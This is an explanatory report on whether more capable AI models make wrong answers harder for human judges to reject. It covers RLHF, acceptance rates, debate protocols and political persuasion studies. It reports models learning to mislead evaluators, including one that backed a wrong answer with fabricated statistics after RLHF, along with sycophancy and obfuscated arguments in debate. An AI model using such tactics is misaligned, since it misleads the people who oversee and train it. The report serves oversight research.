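# Does Greater AI Capability Make Wrong Explanations More Persuasive to Human Judges?

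## What it means for a wrong explanation to persuade, and for a model to be more capable

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers. Developers often have people read an answer with its explanation and decide whether to accept the answer. They use these decisions to help measure how good a model is and to train it further. Both uses depend on people rejecting wrong answers. If larger or more heavily trained models write wrong explanations that people find harder to reject, human checking gets weaker as models improve. Researchers have looked for this effect in political arguments, reading comprehension, computer programs and staged debates between models.

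In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators were given a passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the evaluators had three minutes, which is far too short to read that much. One question concerned the redirection of funds and open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. It supported this with what looked like quotations from the passage, including estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. Even genuine ones would not have supported the answer, since a gain to the national economy is not income for publishers.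 The evaluator accepted the answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The judge is the evaluator, which in some experiments is another model. The rationale is whatever a model offers in support of an answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer, and often it can't. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, for example, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then prompted it again to explain its choice. The judge sees only the text, which can be good in ways that have little to do with the answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured responses and to repair gaps and contradictions in them as they read. Their scores stayed mostly positive even where the content was contradictory or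 out of date.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

When a judge accepts a wrong explanation, the error can do more than mislead that person if the judgement is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

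The usual reward model learns from comparisons. It assigns a score $r$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead in score means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does not check whether the answers are correct. If judges favour wrong answers that come with statistics, the reward model learns to score answers with statistics higher. The same is true of reward models that learn from accept-or-reject decisions on single answers.

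Three quantities are involved: whether the answer is correct, whether a judge with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts a judge would say. Wen and colleagues point out that the reward model's predictions have the same weaknesses as the judges it imitates. Their experiment tested whether a language model learns to exploit those weaknesses, and judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before.

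### Two acceptance rates

To study this, researchers need questions whose answers they know, so that they can sort a judge's decisions by whether the answer was right. The false positive rate, $f$, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. The true positive rate, $t$, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The discrimination gap, $t - f$, is how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. A judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap of 50 points. If the judge accepts 80% of both, the gap is zero, and the judge's approval carries no information about which answers are correct.

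Statisticians call this number Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses it to describe the errors of programs that automatically grade a model's answers during training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models such training mathematically and finds that when the index is zero, the trained model drifts without systematically improving.

Many studies report something simpler, the overall approval rate, which is the share of all answers that judges accept. This mixes three things together. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, then

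$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

If the judge above keeps $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 30% while the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, approval rises from 60% to 75%. The judge still accepts wrong answers at the same rate, so the whole increase comes from the model giving more correct answers. We should therefore expect approval to rise when a model simply becomes more accurate.

Measures of general persuasiveness have a similar problem. An experiment might find that a newer model's arguments shift readers' beliefs further on average, but if it doesn't separate true claims from false ones, the gain could come entirely from better arguments for true claims. It could also come from something that makes both true and false claims more convincing, as longer explanations did in a study by Steyvers and colleagues. They showed 179 participants explanations of different lengths and asked how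 likely the model's answer was to be correct. Participants were more confident in the answer when they saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not seem to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

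In that experiment wrong answers did become more believable, but so did correct ones, and by much the same amount. Whether this counts as wrong explanations becoming more persuasive depends on what one is worried about. A higher $f$ means that more of a given set of errors get past the judge. A smaller $t - f$ means that the judge has become worse at telling errors from correct answers. Either can happen without the other, which is why a study ought to report both rates. (A warning for anyone who goes to the original: Steyvers and colleagues also use the phrase "discrimination gap", but for the difference between how well the model and how well people tell right answers from wrong.)

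Psychologists who study false news have encountered the reverse problem. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains that in signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, a false alarm can have two causes. A person may be bad at distinguishing true from false, or may be inclined to believe things in general. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyses the available experiments on Bad News, a game meant to train people to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical without making them better at distinguishing true news from false. Counting only the false headlines that players believed would have made the game look successful.

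### Three things "more capable" can mean

The other half of the question is no less ambiguous, because developers can make a model more capable in at least three ways.

Developers can make a model more capable by increasing its scale, the size of its initial training, usually measured in computing operations. The largest version of GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, took almost five hundred times as much computation to train as the smallest. A larger model tends to contain more knowledge, which could improve its arguments for any claim, true or false.

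They can also change the post-training, which is all the training after that initial phase that shapes how the model behaves. RLHF is now only one part of this. Lambert also lists training on examples of good responses and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics. The mix matters here because RLHF rewards responses that people approve of, while reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks rewards correct answers, and "more post-training" could mean more of either.

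The third way leaves the model unchanged and selects among its outputs at the time of use. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N candidate responses and a scoring model keeps the one it rates highest. With N at 4, the chosen response ranks on average at the 80th percentile of the model's responses by the scorer's ratings, and with N at 16 at the 94th. A scorer that predicts human approval will select the candidate people are most likely to approve of, while one that detects mistakes will select a correct answer if there is one.

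Studies differ in which of these they vary. Wen and colleagues compared a model of seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with itself after RLHF, so scale was constant. Some experiments with debating models strengthen the debater through best-of-N alone. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tried to separate the effects of scale and post-training by using nine pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared the same initial training, but only one had gone through post-training. Comparisons between two commercial models from different years usually change both scale and post-training, often by amounts that the developer has not published, so it is hard to say which produced the result.

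Zhou and colleagues also found that models without post-training often failed to answer at all, producing text that didn't address the question. Post-trained models did this much less and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. A non-answer can hardly fool a judge, so post-training can put more wrong rationales in front of judges even if no single rationale has become more convincing.

### More convincing errors, but fewer of them

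Suppose Model A is right 60% of the time and judges accept 30% of its errors, while Model B is right 90% of the time and judges accept 60% of its errors.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted ($f$) | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 6 |

The judge accepts half as many errors from B as from A, even though each of B's errors is twice as hard to reject. B makes only ten errors, so even if the judge accepted all of them, the total would not exceed the number accepted from A.

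For someone choosing which model to use, B is better because judges accept six of its errors rather than twelve. For someone who relies on the judge to catch mistakes, B is more troubling. If judges accept 80% of correct answers from both models, the discrimination gap falls from 50 points with A to 20 with B. Of the answers judges reject, 28 out of 40 are wrong with A, but only 4 out of 22 are wrong with B. Judges therefore reject mostly correct answers from B, although the answers they accept from B are more reliable than those they accept from A.

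### The selection problem

Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors tend to fall on harder questions, which the judge would have struggled with anyway. These figures therefore don't show that B argues better for wrong answers than A does.

The figures for A and B can arise even if both models are equally skilled at persuasion. A judge might accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. Model A makes 30 errors on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. The judge accepts six of each, which is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Model B makes 10 errors, all on hard questions, and the judge accepts six, or 60%. The false positive rate is twice as high for B because B makes no errors on easy questions.

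Some evidence suggests that strong models' errors cluster in this way. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores, but models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

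This pattern does not always hold. Zhou and colleagues, whose strongest model was GPT-4 from 2023, found that errors became more common as questions got harder but persisted on easy ones, and that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. The only areas where people checking the outputs seldom passed a wrong answer as correct were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both quick to verify. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) also found that leading models of that time still made mistakes on simple tasks. If a new model mostly eliminates hard errors and leaves easy ones, selection lowers $f$ and could hide a real gain in persuasive skill. So it isn't safe to assume the direction of the selection effect and correct for it.

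That last study also checked widely used test sets by hand and found that, on most of them, the majority of apparent errors came from mislabelled or badly written questions. On some, the share was more than nine in ten. As a model makes fewer real errors, these faults account for more of its apparent ones. A judge who accepts one of these apparent errors may well be right, but the acceptance still counts towards $f$.

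A fair comparison therefore holds the questions and the wrong answers fixed and lets only the rationales differ. One way to do this is to calculate $f$ only on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. They also reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so that whenever both models were wrong, they defended the same answer. With four options, one model might have chosen a more believable wrong answer than the other, and $f$ would then have reflected the judge's reaction to the answer as well as to the rationale. In the example above, restricting the comparison to the hard questions that A and B both miss would give 60% for each.

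The other way is to assign the wrong answer and ask each model to make the best case for it. This works for any question, including ones that a strong model would never get wrong by itself, but it measures how well a model argues on instruction. A model that reaches the wrong answer by itself may write quite a different rationale. Using only questions that both models get wrong by themselves avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer questions to compare and reveals little about the errors that only the weaker model makes.

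## Why greater capability could make wrong answers harder or easier to reject

Suppose an experiment holds the questions and the wrong answers fixed, and a more capable model writes the rationales. There are good reasons to expect judges to accept more of the wrong answers, but also to expect them to accept fewer. The outcome depends mostly on how the judge decides and on whether anyone argues against the wrong answer.

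### Training on approval rewards what judges miss

The simplest argument for a rise in the false positive rate, $f$, is that a reward model misses the same errors as its judges, so optimising for its score removes the errors they can detect and leaves the ones they can't. This doesn't require the language model to have any intention to deceive.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Their theorems about selection apply more widely, to any measurable feature of a response. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has the feature (say, its answer is wrong) and 0 otherwise. Let $U$ be the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that the scoring model rates no higher than this one. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, then changes the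 frequency of the feature by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

where the covariance is over the responses that the model gives without selection. Wrong answers become more common if they are overrepresented among the highest scores, and less common if correct answers are. As N grows, only the very top of the ranking counts. With N at 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. So a scorer can rate wrong answers lower on average and still end up selecting them, because a few wrong answers score extremely well. Shapira and colleagues show that the same reversal can happen in RLHF as the optimisation gets stronger.

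They also identify two limits. Optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores but can't create one. And in their equations for RLHF, the size of the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that had the feature initially. If a model almost never gets a question wrong, the scorer has hardly any wrong answers to choose from. Knowledge and optimisation therefore have opposite effects on the number of errors, but not necessarily on $f$, because among the wrong responses to a given question, a scorer with the judge's preferences will always give the highest score to the one the judge is most likely to accept.

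### Skilled arguers give less away

A clumsy argument for a wrong answer often contains the evidence against it, such as a contradiction or a quotation that supports the other side. A more capable model should make fewer of these slips and be better at choosing what to leave out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes judges make when a single human adviser argues with them happen because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

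Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe similar tactics from debates they ran between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They used ambiguous words and later settled on whichever meaning was convenient. Some made claims that were each true but together gave a false impression.

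An adviser can mislead a judge with only true statements by choosing which ones to present. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who weighs each piece of evidence correctly but ignores that someone chose it. In one version of their model, the pieces of evidence are independent, so each multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Suppose three facts each triple the odds in favour of a wrong answer, and five other facts each triple the odds against it. An adviser arguing unopposed for the wrong answer can move an undecided judge to 27 to 1 in favour by presenting only the first three. If an opponent then presents the other five, the odds become 9 to 1 against.

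### Why lies may be harder to defend

The same example also gives one argument that $f$ should fall. If the truth usually has more evidence behind it, the true side should benefit as both sides get better at finding evidence. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the error that remains after a debate depends on the evidence that the two sides didn't have time to present. A short debate can still go wrong if the false side has a few strong facts and the true side has many weak ones. The true side can also have a harder job, such as showing that all of a hundred conditions hold, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

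The truth advantage is the amount by which arguments for correct answers persuade more than arguments for wrong ones. The best-known reason to expect one comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They propose a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

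The reasoning is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw. In one example, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest debater says the middle of a thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the photograph shows a dog, says the green area is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The argument narrows until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the judge can inspect.

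A short debate can save a judge a lot of calculation. For example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an extremely long time.

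"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and argued for different digits by revealing six pixels in total to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of debates. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won 74.4%. Much of the difficulty of lying came from having to stick to one lie. This matters when a judge hears from only one adviser, because the adviser commits to little unless the judge asks searching questions.

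The claim also depends on how skilled the debaters are. Irving and colleagues note that they must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger liar might tell lies that the opponent can't refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) adds that the claim is about debate at its best, and even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story they are arguing about. The argument is therefore a reason to expect the truth to do better as both sides improve, but not when a capable model argues against a weak critic or without an opponent.

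### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often make arguments where the honest debater knew there was a mistake but couldn't find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime but is extremely hard to factor. A liar claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the liar's claims must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The liar can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano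 don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct dishonest arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones.

The recipe doesn't require the liar to know where the flaw is. The liar picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The liar argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends it with further claims chosen the same way. After enough rounds, the argument contains several substantial falsehoods, and no one involved knows which claims are false.

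Suppose the resulting argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. The honest debater can only say that each step has perhaps a 1% chance of being wrong. If the steps are independent, that would leave a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct 100-step argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

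Greater capability could make wrong answers harder to reject even if models become no more dishonest. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often rely on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. Explaining their reasons in terms a layperson can check may take a far longer argument, in which even the expert might miss an error. As models move further ahead of their judges, more correct answers may need such arguments, and a judge can't safely accept them without also accepting obfuscated arguments for wrong answers.

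Theorists have since found partial solutions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people can check, so the judge can no longer save effort by examining only one disputed point.

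Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming in but change what the critic has to do. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob states how probable each one is. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably tell where Bob is wrong, and she loses on average. Bob could use the same method to defeat some correct arguments, by giving slightly low probabilities to many claims at once. For Alice to be sure of winning when she is right, she therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. (A 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original paper defined this.)

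Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give simpler rules for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and will catch her about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single paper that doesn't support it would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

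When each claim rests on further claims, Bob's chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he catches a lie once in 64 attempts, so the debate has to run many times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts on individual questions. These protocols keep $f$ low by rejecting fragile arguments, including correct ones, so the true positive rate, $t$, also falls on questions where the only feasible arguments are fragile.

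### A toy model of selection

A small calculation shows how the same increase in persuasive skill can make one kind of judgement much worse and another better. The calculation is this report's illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Give every rationale a plausibility score. Scores for wrong answers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for correct answers have the same spread but a mean of 1, so the truth has a modest advantage. A lone adviser presents one rationale, and the judge accepts the answer if the score is above 0.5, the midpoint between the two means. To make the adviser more skilled, let it write N rationales for its assigned answer and present the most plausible. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then

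$$f = 1 - \Phi(0.5)^N, \qquad t = 1 - \Phi(-0.5)^N$$

Alternatively, the judge can compare the best of N rationales for the correct answer with the best of N for the wrong one and choose the more plausible.

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser: wrong answers accepted ($f$) | 30.9% | 77.1% | 99.7% |
| Lone adviser: correct answers accepted ($t$) | 69.1% | 99.1% | nearly 100% |
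| Discrimination gap ($t - f$) | 38 points | 22 points | 0.3 points |
| Comparison: correct answer wins | 76.0% | 84.5% | 90.6% |

Choosing the best of 16 raises the average score by about 1.8, whether the answer is right or wrong. With a lone adviser, the judge's threshold stays at 0.5, so the judge accepts almost everything. When the judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, the increase is the same on both sides and cancels out. Selection also reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to about 0.54, so the right answer, with its one-point average lead, wins more often. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports opposite trends of this kind, with stronger debaters making judges more accurate and stronger lone advisers making them less accurate.

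The comparison is valid only if both sides improve. If the wrong side presents the best of 16 rationales and the correct side gets one attempt, the correct answer wins only 25% of the time.

### If the judge raises the threshold

The collapse with a lone adviser happens because the judge keeps applying a standard that suited weaker arguments. If the judge instead raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.35 when N is 4, and to 2.0 when N is 16, the share of wrong answers accepted stays at 31%, while the share of correct answers accepted rises from 69% to 83% and then 94%. The gap between the two shares grows from 38 points to 63. A judge who knows how good the adviser is can therefore learn more from a skilled adviser than from a less skilled one.

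This result depends on the shape of the noise distribution. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) study the same problem in economics, where a researcher collects several results and reports the most favourable one to an evaluator. They prove that more selection always helps an evaluator who allows for it if the noise is normal, but always hurts if the noise is exponential, which produces more extreme high values. If the toy model used exponential noise with the same standard deviation, the gap at the best possible threshold would fall from 63 points at N = 1 to 36 at N = 16.

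A real judge also has to work out how far to raise the threshold, and can't tell from one polished rationale how many others the adviser rejected. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to harm the evaluator. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which people played researchers and evaluators. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the evidence, although the theory predicted that they would sometimes lose.

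An older result in economics suggests that competition between advisers can't fully replace this kind of scepticism. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers, but that competition is not generally enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

### If wrong rationales vary more than right ones

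The comparison also has a weakness, because the toy model gives right and wrong rationales the same spread when there may be many more ways to argue for a falsehood, from the absurd to the brilliant. Irving and colleagues give a reason to expect this in debates that end in a simple win or loss. A debater who is behind has little to lose by taking risks, which may include trying to mislead the judge.

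If the scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2 and everything else stays the same, the correct answer wins 67% of comparisons with one rationale a side, 50% with the best of 4, and only 27% with the best of 16. The average wrong rationale is still less plausible than the average correct one, but the best wrong ones are more plausible than the best correct ones. This is the toy model's version of the reversal that Shapira and colleagues describe. The difference in spread has to be large to matter in practice. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the correct answer keeps its lead until N reaches the millions.

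Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem here for a judge with only one adviser. With N at 16 and a threshold of 3, the judge would accept 67% of wrong answers and 31% of correct ones, which is worse than ignoring the rationales.

### What experiments can test

If judges keep a fixed standard, making a lone adviser more persuasive should raise both $f$ and $t$. The gap between them should shrink most clearly once judges already accept nearly all the correct answers, because $t$ has no room to rise. An experiment that starts with weak advisers could therefore find that $f$ rises while the gap barely changes or even grows. If judges learn how persuasive the adviser is and adjust their standard, for example after getting feedback on their mistakes, $f$ should rise less or not at all.

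In debates between equally strong models, the correct side should win more often as both improve. If it wins less often, this may be because wrong rationales vary more in plausibility. Researchers can check this by collecting many rationales for the same answers and asking judges to rate them. Strengthening only the side that argues for the wrong answer should raise $f$ even in a debate.

If obfuscation is the problem, by contrast, critics should help judges when an error sits in one identifiable place, but much less when a long argument depends on every step, even if the critic is as capable as the model it criticises. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a test to run beforehand. A critic should help only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

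## Political persuasion experiments that compare models of different sizes and training

Most of the large experiments that vary a model's scale or post-training measure changes in political opinion. Participants read an argument about a policy, or discuss the policy with a model, and then rate how strongly they agree with it. The model is the only adviser and argues for whichever side the researchers assign. Most policy questions have no correct answer, so these experiments can't give a false positive rate, but they do show which changes to a model make it more persuasive. Because policy arguments contain many claims that are true or false, the experiments can also show how those changes affect accuracy.

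### Single messages

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (Durmus et al., 2024) was an early comparison of three generations of the company's Claude models. Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects where few people have firm views, such as the regulation of AI companions. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Among both the small and the large models, each generation changed opinions more than the one before. Arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, were about as persuasive as those by human writers, who had no special training in persuasion. However, scale and post-training probably changed together, as in most comparisons between commercial models.

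Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They gave the same post-training to 22 openly available models and added two commercial ones. Of the 25,982 American participants, those in the AI group each read one message about one of ten policies. A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with model size, by what works out to about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

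The two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters. A curve in which persuasiveness levels off fitted the data somewhat better than one in which it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. If the curve that levels off is right, going from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion would add only 1.25 points.

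Part of the apparent effect of scale may be a one-time gain from models becoming able to write a usable argument. That gain would be little evidence of how strong models compare with each other. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect, and size mattered less when the analysis adjusted for these scores. The largest models already had full marks, so they could not improve further on this measure. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits what Zhou and colleagues found about models that fail to answer the question.

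### Conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is a much larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and a model tried to persuade them of it in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

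A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, which suggests that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

To measure the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues again gave a set of open models identical post-training. They also tested commercial and other models as their developers had released them.

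| Models | Change in persuasive effect per tenfold increase in training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best test of scale, and it has a clear but small upward trend. The smallest of these models had only half a billion parameters, so incoherent replies may have contributed to the trend here too. The third row has no reliable trend, since its interval runs from a slight fall to a rise about as large as the second row's. Differences in the developers' post-training could hide an effect of scale.

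If the overall trend continued, a model with a hundred times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be noticeably but not overwhelmingly more persuasive, adding about 3.2 points to an effect of 10.6.

### Post-training for persuasion

The experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers treat as equal in scale and different only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both of which outsiders believe to be much larger.

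OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't show why the newer one was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of their own post-training. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had almost no effect on persuasion (+0.26 points, not statistically significant).

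The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N sampling. Although this method only selected from replies the persuading model could already write, Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

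Across Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, using a reward model to select replies added 2.3 points to a starting persuasive effect of 7.3. Across commercial models, it added 0.6 points to 9.8. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's replies may be more alike, giving the reward model less to choose from. If replies vary half as much in persuasiveness, the gain from selection is also halved. The developers' post-training may also have already made these models more persuasive.

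Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. Their evidence is good but somewhat uneven. The 3.5-point gain is the largest post-training difference they found, whereas the figure for scale is an average. Imitation had almost no effect, and selection improved commercial models by less than the trend predicts for a tenfold increase in compute. The results do establish that a small model can match a much larger one if someone optimises its replies for persuasion, so scale alone is a poor guide to how persuasive a model will be.

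### More claims, more persuasion

The researchers also randomly gave the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than this basic prompt, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. Giving models personal information about the participant, such as their initial view and the reasons for it, increased the effect by less than half a point.

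To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

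Extra claims probably don't explain all of the 2.3-point gain. Among the open models, selecting replies with the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about a seventh of the gain. The rest presumably came from other features of the selected replies.

Such correlations also can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It compared models with people who had strong incentives to do well, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. They also wrote much more, and faster. Their average reply was 294 words long and appeared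 almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

The researchers then invited the debaters back, let them practise against the models, and limited some of the models to replies of human length at human speed. The limit cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Models without the limit still outperformed the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the advantage disappeared when the limit applied. Because the limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, this result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. But when the researchers analysed words and claims together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

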